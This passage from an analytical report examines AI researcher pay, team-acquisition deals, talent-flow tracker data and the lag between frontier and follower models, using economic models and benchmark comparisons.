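The rows nearer the bottom also describe an elite. *AI人才薪酬飙升* (2026), by Sun Xin of the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, reports average pay for January to April from the professional network Maimai. AI scientists and team heads averaged 132,796 yuan a month. Algorithm researchers averaged 74,441 yuan a month, or about 890,000 yuan ($124,000) a year, which is less than half of 36Kr's figure for an ordinary researcher. Maimai's averages may leave out bonuses and shares, but the gap is probably also due to 36Kr's sources, who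 work at or recruit for the leading model companies. A doctoral intern on 5,000 yuan a day earns about 105,000 yuan in a month of 21 working days, more than Maimai's average for algorithm researchers.

American figures for 2026 are less complete. Anthropic's average of $1.28 million covers everyone from researchers to accountants. Most figures for individual researchers at the other labs date from 2025, when Nolan reported a rumour that OpenAI's top researchers earned over $10 million a year. Further down the market, Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that Serval, an AI start-up trying to fill 100 engineering posts, offered a $30,000 signing bonus, $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate, and a $10,000 holiday.

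Some candidates can't be won with money. Matt Ward, head of recruiting at the coding-tool company Cursor, described his methods on a podcast that 凤凰网 covered in August 2026. His staff hold daily meetings about a single candidate, and they bought an unusual stringed instrument for one who had trained as a classical violinist. Ward says he starts by assuming that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well. This is a recruiting rule, not a count, but it suggests that pay understates how much some employers want particular people.

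### The prices of whole teams

Since 2024, large companies have also paid for teams without buying the companies that employed them. The buyer hires the founders and main staff directly and pays their old company for a licence to its technology. This avoids the long review a merger would need. Ning counts at least six such deals, worth over $40 billion in total.

| Buyer | Company | Reported price | What the buyer received |
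|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | A licence, a waiver of legal claims and nearly all the staff |
| Amazon | Adept | about $330 million | A licence, the founders and key staff |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | A licence and the two founders |
| Google | Windsurf | about $2.4 billion | A licence and the core team |
| Meta | Scale AI | $14 to $15 billion | 49 percent of the company, and its founder as chief AI officer |
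| Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | A licence to chip technology, and staff |

Dividing these prices by the number of people who moved would not give a price for talent. Meta got almost half of a working data business along with Scale's founder, and the prices for Scale and Groq account for most of the $40 billion. The licence fee also goes largely to the old company's investors. At Inflection, according to a review by the venture firm Founder Collective that Ning cites, early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money and ordinary employees' share options were worth almost nothing.

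Inflection is probably the most useful case, because Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models and can't have needed Inflection's very badly. If most of the $650 million was for the people, and there were say 70 of them, Microsoft paid about $9 million each. This is a one-off price for years of work, so it is far below what Meta offered star researchers a year later. It could still overstate the value of individual skill, since Microsoft got people who already worked well together.

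### What a better researcher is worth to a large lab

Part of the explanation for star pay is simple arithmetic. Let *B* be a lab's yearly compute budget, and suppose a researcher's ideas make all of that compute more efficient by a small fraction *s*. The lab can then get its old results for *B*/(1 + *s*), so the saving is

*B* − *B*/(1 + *s*) = *sB*/(1 + *s*) ≈ *sB*

With *s* at 1 percent, the same researcher produces a gain of about $100 million on a budget of $10 billion and $1 million on a budget of $100 million. The larger lab could pay her $50 million a year and keep half the gain, but the smaller one would lose heavily at that salary.

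Anthropic's accounts provide a real value for *B*. EconoTimes reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or nearly $18 billion a year. One percent of that is about $180 million. But much of this compute serves customers, and a better training method may not make serving cheaper. If the improvement applies to only half the budget, the gain is about $90 million. Staff are a smaller expense than compute. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses for that quarter at $17.5 billion, so pay was about a tenth of the total.

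In the formula, *s* can't be 1 percent for everyone. If each of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical employees made compute 1 percent more efficient every year, and the gains multiplied, efficiency would rise by a factor of about nine trillion a year. The typical *s* must therefore be very small, and 1 percent is plausible for only a few people. Labs also can't easily tell what someone's *s* will be before hiring them. If one recruit in ten delivers 1 percent and the other nine deliver nothing, a lab with a $10 billion budget that can't tell them apart in advance should value each of the ten at $10 million a year.

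Other measures of a company's size lead to the same conclusion. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, pointed out to The Philadelphia Inquirer that Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024. Someone who raised that by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. A rise of 0.16 percent for one year would cover that pay. Goldfarb added that nobody knows how transformative AI will be, so it is too early to tell whether star researchers are overpaid.

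If *sB* explains star pay, pay should be lower where budgets are lower, and the figures roughly fit that. Ning puts Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8 billion yuan, or about $29 billion a year at that rate. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion, and their average of $175 billion each is about six times Tencent's spending. Meta's star pay of $50 to $75 million a year is about four or five times the 100 million yuan that Chinese stars get. The comparison is rough, because the Meta figures are from 2025 and capital spending pays for much besides research.

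### Why tiny differences in talent lead to huge differences in pay

The calculation above gives the most a lab would pay, but actual pay also depends on who else is available. Two well-known economic models account for this.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen gave two conditions under which a few performers earn much more than others who are nearly as good. First, quantity doesn't make up for quality, so hearing several mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing one great one. Second, a performer can reach a larger audience without much more effort. When both hold, the best performers serve most of the market, and income rises much faster than talent. Training recipes fit both conditions well, because ten poor recipes don't add up to a good one, and a good recipe takes no more effort to design if the lab runs it on ten times as many chips.

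Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier applied a related idea to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, the largest firm hires the most talented executive because talent is worth most there, the second-largest hires the next, and so on. Each firm has to pay just enough to stop the firm below it from making a better offer. For AI labs, rank the budgets as *B*₁, *B*₂, … and the researchers' gains as *s*₁, *s*₂, …, both from the largest down. The pay *w*ₙ of the researcher in place *n* is then

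*w*ₙ = *w*ₙ₊₁ + (*s*ₙ − *s*ₙ₊₁) × *B*ₙ₊₁

The table shows this calculation for three imaginary labs that each hire one researcher. The third researcher earns $1 million because they could earn that much outside the field.

| Lab | Budget | Researcher's gain | Pay | Pay if every budget were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 billion | 1.0% | $10 million | $91 million |
| Second | $8 billion | 0.9% | $2 million | $11 million |
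| Third | $1 billion | 0.8% | $1 million | $1 million |

The best researcher earns five times as much as the second, although the gain they bring is only a tenth of a percentage point larger. With larger budgets, the same person earns $91 million, even though nobody's ability has changed. A rich new bidder also raises pay. If the third lab's budget rose from $1 billion to $8 billion, the second researcher's pay would rise to $9 million and the first's to $17 million. Meta's arrival as a bidder in 2025 may have raised pay in this way, even for people it never hired.

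In Gabaix and Landier's estimates for real companies, differences in pay were even more out of proportion to differences in talent. Replacing the executive ranked 250th with the one ranked first would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the first earned over 500 percent more. They also found that if one firm doubles in size, its executive's pay rises by about 26 percent, while if all firms double, all executives' pay doubles. On their account, the growth of large companies could explain the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 without any change in the scarcity of talent.

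Star pay is therefore weak evidence of how many good researchers there are. Suppose 100,000 more people in the example could deliver 0.8 percent. The top researcher would still earn $10 million. If all of them could deliver 0.9 percent, her pay would fall only to $9 million. It would fall to $1 million only if many people could match her exactly. So $50 million a year is evidence that a rich employer thinks very few people equal the best. A lab that can manage with someone slightly worse might have thousands of candidates.

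The models don't account for labs employing many researchers whose work overlaps, or for employers being unable to rank them accurately. Executives' results are at least partly visible in company accounts, whereas a researcher's contribution to an AI model is usually known only to colleagues. Employers may therefore pay for reputation, and a mistaken reputation would affect pay just as a real difference in talent does.

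### Other reasons to pay so much

Some of a large offer may only replace what the recruit gives up. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned ones if they leave early. A researcher with $80 million in unearned shares gains only $20 million from a $100 million offer. Replacing lost shares probably accounts for a good part of the offers to OpenAI's staff, and after Anthropic's listing it should raise the pay needed to recruit anyone who works there, whether or not their skills are rare. But it doesn't explain Meta's $200 million contract with the engineer from Apple well. Apple's chief executive received $63 million in 2024, so a team leader there is very unlikely to have given up anything close to $200 million.

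A company can also learn a rival's training methods by hiring its researchers. Zhou Chang led pretraining of multimodal models (those that handle images and video as well as text) at Alibaba before ByteDance hired him in 2024 for over 10 million yuan a year. According to 36Kr, his arrival quickly led to advances that ByteDance later used to build its successful video model Seedance. One full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so hiring someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a newcomer several times what it pays them.

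If companies are paying for knowledge of a team's methods, then that knowledge is scarce rather than talent, and it won't stay scarce for long. The premium should be highest for people from the leading lab, and lower for the fifth person to leave a team than for the first. It should also shrink as the methods spread, and 36Kr reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

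Companies may also pay to keep a researcher away from a competitor. Ning argues that this is the main reason for the highest offers, and that companies consider how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. If *L* is that loss, the most a lab should pay rises from *sB* to *sB* + *L*. Two labs competing for one market could then bid a researcher's pay above what either gains from the work.

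There is fairly direct evidence that companies pay to keep researchers from working for rivals. Nolan's 2025 article says that Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to agreements not to join a competitor for six to 12 months after leaving, and paid their full salaries meanwhile. The company gets no work in return, but the researchers' knowledge goes out of date while they wait. An employee of the Chinese company that targeted a rival's ten most important people told 36Kr that if any refused to join, the company would urge them to found start-ups and help them find investors, which would weaken the rival without adding anyone to its own staff.

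The last explanation is that companies are trying to buy something that belongs to a team. Amy Anton, who recruits AI staff for the investment firm Lightspeed, told the Inquirer that a famous hire attracts others, much as a star quarterback does, but that a talented team also needs cohesion. Part of a star's pay may therefore be for attracting other hires. It may also be partly a mistake, if the employer credits one person with a group's results. If this explanation is right, buying whole teams makes sense, and a group should cost more than its members could get separately in total. The published deals can't be used to test that, because their prices cover both people and technology and can't be separated well enough.

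### Entry-level pay and the case for a general shortage

Entry-level pay is a better sign of a general shortage than stars' pay. A new researcher directs little compute, so a large budget adds much less to the value of her skill than to a star's. Her pay depends more on how many others could do the same work. If capable people were scarce at every level, employers would bid up beginners' pay, accept weaker candidates and train them. In the example with three labs, budgets affected everyone's pay except the last person's, which depended only on what she could earn elsewhere.

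The American evidence mostly points away from a general shortage. Nolan cites 2025 figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that new graduates made up only 7 percent of hires at the largest technology companies, less than half their share in 2019, and under 6 percent at start-ups. Companies desperate for people would not have cut back on new graduates. But these figures cover the whole technology industry, which could have too many junior programmers and too few junior AI researchers. Serval's $30,000 bonuses suggest that engineers with the right skills take some effort to find, but the sum is small compared with what stars are paid.

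Pay in China is harder for the sceptic to explain, because it has risen at every level. An ordinary researcher told 36Kr that 2 million yuan a year is now the minimum acceptable offer, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns averaged 10,000 yuan a month two years ago, and some now earn that in two days. Companies would have no reason to pay interns this much if only a few geniuses were scarce. ByteDance also raised its spending on bonuses by 35 percent at the end of 2025 and spent much more on pay rises.

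Some of this evidence should be discounted. Comparing today's best-paid interns with the average intern of two years ago exaggerates the rise. Employers may also be hiring the most expensive graduates in the hope that they become stars, in which case their pay belongs with star pay. More importantly, employers have become choosier, whereas in a general shortage they would lower their standards. Allen told 凤凰网 that candidates he would score at 60 or 70 out of 100 used to get offers, while companies now pay only for those at 80 or 90. People with mediocre records are quickly losing bargaining power, and his clients are advertising fewer posts for general-purpose models.

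Rising demand probably explains most of what is left. The number of Chinese researchers can't have halved in the year ordinary pay doubled, but companies had far more money to spend, and new researchers take years to train. There does seem to be a shortage of people with a few years of good experience, a larger group than the stars but a smaller one than AI graduates. How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly others can get that experience.

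A fall in spending would help separate these explanations. Ning notes that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its business brings in, and that technology companies' borrowing has risen by about 70 percent. If star pay collapsed when money ran short, that would be strong evidence that budgets had been driving it. If ordinary researchers' pay held up at the same time, that would be a good reason to think their skills are scarce.

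## Read the talent-flow trackers

A lab short of experienced researchers can hire them from a rival, or hire people from outside the field and let them learn. Talent-flow trackers follow who joins and leaves each employer, so they should show which approach labs use more. But their figures are less exact than they look, and two trackers from August 2026 seem to contradict each other about Meta.

### How firms build the trackers

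Most trackers start from online profiles. The investment firm SignalFire holds records on more than 650 million people, and the data behind its 2025 report came from LinkedIn, according to the technology site Dataconomy. Software reads the employers, job titles and dates in each profile, groups people by title, and records a move when the employer changes. Other trackers use the affiliations that authors list on research papers, or press reports of job moves.

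Many people update their profiles months after changing jobs, which distorts the figures most for the fastest-growing companies. If everyone updated three months late, a tracker would show each lab's headcount from three months ago. At the growth rates Zeki reports, that headcount would be 6 percent too low for Google DeepMind, which is growing by 27 percent a year, and 21 percent too low for Anthropic, which is growing by 152 percent.

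Job titles cause other errors. A search for research scientists will miss many people at OpenAI and Anthropic whose title is only "member of technical staff". Someone who only changes title can also appear to have left the company.

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) leaves Meta out of its comparison of AI labs because LinkedIn has no separate entry for Meta's AI staff. Anyone building a tracker that includes Meta has to decide whom to count. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that this unit alone has 6,500 people, including some engineers whom Meta drafted to label data.

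Some people are missing altogether because they keep no public profile or their employer restricts what they publish. Nolan cites a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Rules like that hide researchers from any tracker based on papers, and are most likely to hide the people who work on the leading models.

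Press reports are the least stable source. Keenable, an automated web-search service, produced three lists of people who moved directly between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026) has 20 moves, *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) has 41, and *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) has 68. The busiest routes also differ. In the shortest list, the busiest after OpenAI to Meta is DeepMind to Anthropic, with three people. In the longest, 13 people moved to Meta from DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Such lists are useful for finding names to check, but they are unreliable for measuring flows.

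### Anthropic's 8 to 1 advantage over OpenAI

The most quoted tracker result comes from SignalFire's 2025 report. It found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic also had the highest retention, keeping 80 percent of the employees hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

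A ratio of 8 to 1 could mean eight engineers against one or 800 against 100. It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. In late 2023 OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic. If staff at both had been equally likely to switch, a plain count would have shown 2.6 moves to Anthropic for each move to OpenAI. So if the 8 to 1 ratio is a plain count, an engineer at OpenAI was perhaps three times as likely to switch as one at Anthropic, which is still a large difference.

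The retention figures have a similar weakness. If they give the share of people hired in those two years who were still there at the end, they favour companies that hired most of their people recently, because new employees have had little time to leave. If two companies each lost 22 percent of their staff a year, one that hired at a steady pace would show 79 percent retention, while one whose hiring grew by 152 percent a year would show 84 percent. That five-point difference is much smaller than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI was growing fast too, so most of the gap is probably real.

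SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update either result. It mainly covers the mix of jobs at technology companies, where research engineers' share of engineering jobs has grown by 28 percent since 2022. It also covers the structure of six labs, where 9.2 percent of employees work in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at the big technology companies. The 8 to 1 ratio therefore describes the market before Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025 and is not a current figure.

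### Arrivals per departure

Zeki's figures are newer and cover only research and advanced-engineering staff. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 of these staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

It is tempting to read these ratios as a measure of loyalty, but they depend at least as much on growth. Suppose a lab starts the year with *N* researchers, grows by a fraction *g*, and loses a fraction *a* of its starting staff. It has to hire *aN* people to replace the leavers and another *gN* to grow. Arrivals per departure are therefore

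*R* = (*g* + *a*)/*a* = 1 + *g*/*a*

Rearranging gives the exit rate, *a* = *g*/(*R* − 1). The table applies this to the three labs for which Zeki's growth rates are public. The last column shows what each ratio would be if every lab lost people at Anthropic's rate.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth | Implied exit rate | Ratio at Anthropic's exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 7% | 22 |
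| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 21% | 14.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 27% | 27% | 4.7 |

If DeepMind's researchers were exactly as loyal as Anthropic's, its ratio would still be under 5. Most of the difference between 22 and 2 therefore comes from growth. (Measuring exits against average staff during the year, which is fairer to a fast-growing lab, raises DeepMind's figure to 6.4 and leaves the conclusion the same.)

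The implied exit rates are much less reliable, because the published growth rates and ratios cover different periods. The growth rates appear to be yearly averages since 2022, while the ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic are for 2025 and DeepMind's is for a single quarter of 2026. Combining DeepMind's average growth with its 2023 ratio instead gives an exit rate of 2.5 percent, less than a tenth of the figure in the table. DeepMind has most likely been growing more slowly recently. If it now loses 10 percent of its researchers a year, a ratio of 2 means it is growing by 10 percent a year.

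Other data suggest that Anthropic loses more than 7 percent of its people a year. Even if everyone in the group SignalFire tracked had joined two full years earlier, keeping only 80 percent of them would mean an exit rate of about 11 percent a year. The tracker People in AI, which Ning cites in his essay on pay, implies a much higher rate. According to its data, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 percent in the 12 months to August 2026, and nearly three-quarters of the researchers in the pool at the end had joined during that time. If 100 researchers became 250 and about 183 were new, only 67 of the original 100 remained. The other third had either left or changed to titles that the search didn't cover.

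The trackers' growth figures are much closer, at 152 percent from Zeki and 150 percent from People in AI. The headcounts in Anthropic's own filing imply about 169 percent a year for all staff. Anthropic is clearly gaining researchers very quickly, but how well it keeps them is uncertain. Its shares were about to become tradable, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers moved to get equity before a listing. They may be less inclined to stay once they can sell.

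Zeki also found that DeepMind's share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. The smaller share may not mean that DeepMind hired fewer people. If total hiring in the region had grown 2.6-fold, DeepMind would have hired as many people as before.

The other finding is that language-model and multimodal specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months and 15.6 percent of those who joined. Zeki treats this as a net loss, which it would be only if DeepMind hired fewer than 1.23 people for each one who left. At two arrivals per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners would include about 31, a gain of 12.

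### Two opposite results for Meta

People in AI found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the 12 months to August 2026 and lost 785, a net loss of seven. Ning puts the exit rate at about 19 percent, the highest of the four labs compared. At that exit rate, Zeki's 2025 ratio of three hires to one departure would mean that Meta's research staff was growing by 38 percent a year.

The two results can both be right because their periods only partly overlap. The example below uses invented figures and, for simplicity, takes People in AI's year to be mid-2025 to mid-2026.

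| Half-year | Joined Meta | Left Meta |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 900 | 200 |
| July to December 2025 | 600 | 300 |
| January to June 2026 | 178 | 485 |

In calendar 2025, 1,500 people join and 500 leave, which matches Zeki's 3 to 1 ratio. From July 2025 to June 2026, 778 join and 785 leave, which matches People in AI. These can both hold if hiring slows and departures rise in 2026. That is plausible, since Meta's big recruiting drive came in mid-2025 and Axios reports that several of its prized recruits soon left.

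The trackers also count different people. Zeki includes several kinds of engineer, while People in AI looked for research scientists. This difference probably matters less than the difference in dates. For engineers alone to turn 778 arrivals and 785 departures into a ratio of 3 to 1, Meta would have had to hire nearly 2,500 engineers if it lost 300.

People in AI's figure is the better guide to Meta's current position because it is more recent, but it is rough. Ning warns that the data come from self-reported LinkedIn profiles filtered by keyword, and that comparisons between companies show only a direction. A net change of seven people is far smaller than the likely error, so it shows at most that Meta's pool of research scientists had roughly stopped growing.

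### The balance between countries

National comparisons mostly use papers instead of profiles. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), draws on papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people, and the study covers more than 10,000 of them. It continues the Global AI Talent Tracker, last updated with 2022 data by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. Both studies treat the country where a person earned their undergraduate degree as their country of origin.

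| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

The United States keeps 89 percent of the researchers it educates, more than South Korea (77 percent), China or Europe (60 percent). Ma and Yang say more Chinese researchers now stay at home, likely because China's AI industry offers more jobs and the United States has tightened its visa rules. The distinction between these reasons matters for a forecast because a new American government could relax visa rules within months but couldn't make Chinese jobs less attractive.

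The study also gives the United States a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is almost certainly the number of sampled authors who now work in the country minus the number who took their first degree there, so the moves could have happened at any time since those people graduated. The arithmetic for the United States fits this reading. The sample is 40 percent of 25,677 authors, or about 10,270 people. About 1,335 of them (13 percent) have a first degree from the United States, and adding 2,145 gives 3,480, or 34 percent of the sample, which matches the share who work there.

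The sample is also weak evidence about frontier labs. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution between 2022 and 2025, but Google's research arm had become stricter about publishing in the meantime, so the change may partly reflect fewer papers rather than fewer researchers. The sample is far too broad to reveal anything about run leads. If 100 American run leads were all NeurIPS authors and all moved to China, the American share would fall by less than half a percentage point. National shares are better evidence of how many people labs could recruit and train.

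### Moves between labs and arrivals from outside

In 2026 Luke Metz went from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI and then to Meta, as Fried (2026) reported in August in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. His colleague Barret Zoph also went to OpenAI and then, according to Keenable, to Google DeepMind. A tracker would count four moves, but the number of researchers worldwide with their experience didn't change.

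Much of the movement is from one leading lab to another. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki. At least 60 percent therefore went to other leading labs.

Moves between labs raise pay because the lab that loses someone must outbid others for a replacement or pay more to keep the people who remain. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. Axios describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people. This competition can push pay up for years even if the number of capable researchers doesn't fall.

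When researchers change employers, they also spread knowledge of training methods, since the team they leave usually retains it. Chinese recruiters seem to have followed these methods from one company to the next. Zhao Jie, a headhunter quoted by 徐 (2026), in *AI人才3次大迁徙*, recalled that employers first competed for pretraining staff. They recruited from the team behind Baidu's Ernie model, then from six prominent start-ups, and then from Alibaba. If the skill belonged to a few exceptional individuals, recruiters should have kept pursuing the same people. The shift from team to team suggests that they wanted experience of whichever methods were working best, though Zhao's account is too brief to rule out that a few people were behind each success.

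The trackers don't measure how departures slowly add to the supply of experienced people. Each departure opens a post where someone else can learn. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines, about 20 of its first 60 or so staff came from OpenAI. If OpenAI filled any of their old posts, new people got a chance to do the same work. Higher turnover means more people hold each lead post over time, so frequent moves can increase the number of proven leads even as the shortage seems worse at each lab.

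Only arrivals from universities and other industries enlarge the total pool of research staff, and these seem to outnumber moves between labs. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector had grown by 23 percent a year since 2022. If headcount grew at the same rate, the 20,900 people Zeki follows at ten companies would have numbered about 17,000 a year earlier, and the roughly 3,900 added since would have come from outside the group. If 10 percent of the original 17,000 also left their jobs, and 60 percent of them joined another of the ten companies, as DeepMind's leavers did, about 1,000 people would have moved within the group and another 700 would have needed replacing. That makes about 4,600 newcomers, or more than four for each person who moved between labs. If headcount grew by only 10 percent, there would still be more than two.

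Anthropic's researchers had been at the company for a median of only 0.8 years, according to People in AI, but Ning reports that the team averages 12 to 16 years of working experience. Careers that long began well before ChatGPT, so most of these people must have learned their trade on something other than today's models. This is fairly good evidence that labs can turn experienced engineers and scientists from elsewhere into useful research staff.

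Overall hiring data is much weaker evidence about run leads, because a lab could fill 2,000 ordinary research posts from outside and still hire every run lead from a rival. The share of newly appointed run leads who had never worked at another frontier lab would settle this, but none of the main trackers publishes it. Someone making an estimate could collect it by hand, since there are only a hundred or so careers to check.

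### Non-competes and other brakes

Some employers slow these moves by contract. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Under a paid notice period, often called garden leave, the employee stays on the payroll without working. DeepMind reportedly combines the two in paid bans of six to 12 months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all employee non-competes, so these clauses matter most elsewhere, including at DeepMind's London headquarters.

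Such clauses reduce the number of people at work only slightly. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 10 percent of them a year and keeps half of those who leave from working for nine months, about 38 people are idle at any time. The clauses do more to slow the spread of recipes, and they also distort the trackers. A researcher on garden leave may still list the old employer, so the trackers may not show the move until up to a year after the decision to leave.

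Money can keep people at a lab without any such clause. Ning notes that top researchers often sign four-year contracts, and that some large signing bonuses have a clawback, which requires anyone who leaves early to repay part of the money. Unvested shares work similarly. A low exit rate can therefore mean that leaving is expensive, and many people may leave a lab soon after they become free to sell their shares.

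Companies can also go to court over what a recruit knows. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI and that Apple is suing. Apple alleges that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple wins, labs may become more careful about what they ask in interviews, which would slow the spread of recipes more than the movement of people.

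## Measure how fast newcomers and rivals reproduce frontier results

To see how well an organisation can do without frontier researchers, it helps to look at companies that never employed them, because job moves show only where researchers go. If only a few dozen people in the world could lead a frontier training run, a company with none of them should take years to match a frontier model, if it ever does. But if many people could lead one, such a company should catch up soon after it has enough chips and knows what to aim for.

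The reproduction lag is the time between a lab's showing a result and another organisation's matching it. There are three useful versions:

- A score lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
- A method lag is the time others need to rebuild one technique after its inventor reveals it.
- A founding time runs from the start of a company to its first competitive model.

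The time a rival takes to reproduce a frontier result depends on more than skill. The rival has to work out the method, run the training and prepare a release, and talent matters mostly for the first step. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a training run, so a rival that fully understood a new model on the day it appeared would still be about three months behind if it had to train its own from scratch.

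### Gaps in benchmark scores

Most published score lags compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This roughly compares leaders with followers, since the leading models are closed and many of the strongest Chinese ones are open.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each major open-weight model became available a public closed model had first scored at least as high. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps on one scale over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. On December 3, Kimi still led the open-weight models, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo,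 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Published estimates often mix the lag at release with the lag on an average day. If a new best open-weight model appeared every 100 days, and each was 64 days behind on arrival, the lag on an average day would be 114 days. That figure is relevant to someone choosing a model to use, while the lag at release is better for judging the developers.

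Sixty-four days is also too short for Moonshot to have seen Fable 5.1 and then trained a large model from scratch. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, Moonshot's July model, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot had therefore done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out. A lag this short shows how far apart two labs are while both keep improving, rather than how fast one can copy the other.

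Even a company with plenty of chips and famous researchers can be weeks behind. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it tied with Fable 5.1, then about six weeks old, on a general capability index. The two companies' lags come from different indexes, but Moonshot's nine weeks don't look like a sign of a desperate lack of talent when compared with Google's six.

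The lag is longer when averaged over several models. On the same Epoch AI index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025. Leading models improved a great deal between those dates, so the followers must have improved at nearly the same pace, which would be surprising if only a few people knew how to make models better.

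Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of about 4.4 months between open-weight and closed models, based on the length of the tasks they can complete in tests by the evaluator METR. In 4.4 months, closed models improve enough to handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast is weakly supported because METR has tested few of them.

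In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was about level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

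The six to seven months are counted to October, however, and Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models* puts GLM-5.3's release in August, when it was about four to five months behind. This is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

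A follower can also gain the same ability as a leader but be worse at it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic, where they work, had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. By this measure, Zhipu was four months behind. But GLM-5.3 hasn't reached Mythos Preview's score of 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index.

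### The models that followed o1

OpenAI's o1 is a better case for measuring how long one idea takes to spread, which score lags can't show because they combine hundreds of improvements. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model that reasons through a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had used RL training and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It kept the details of the method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

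| Developer | Reasoning model | Public release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 158 |
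| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

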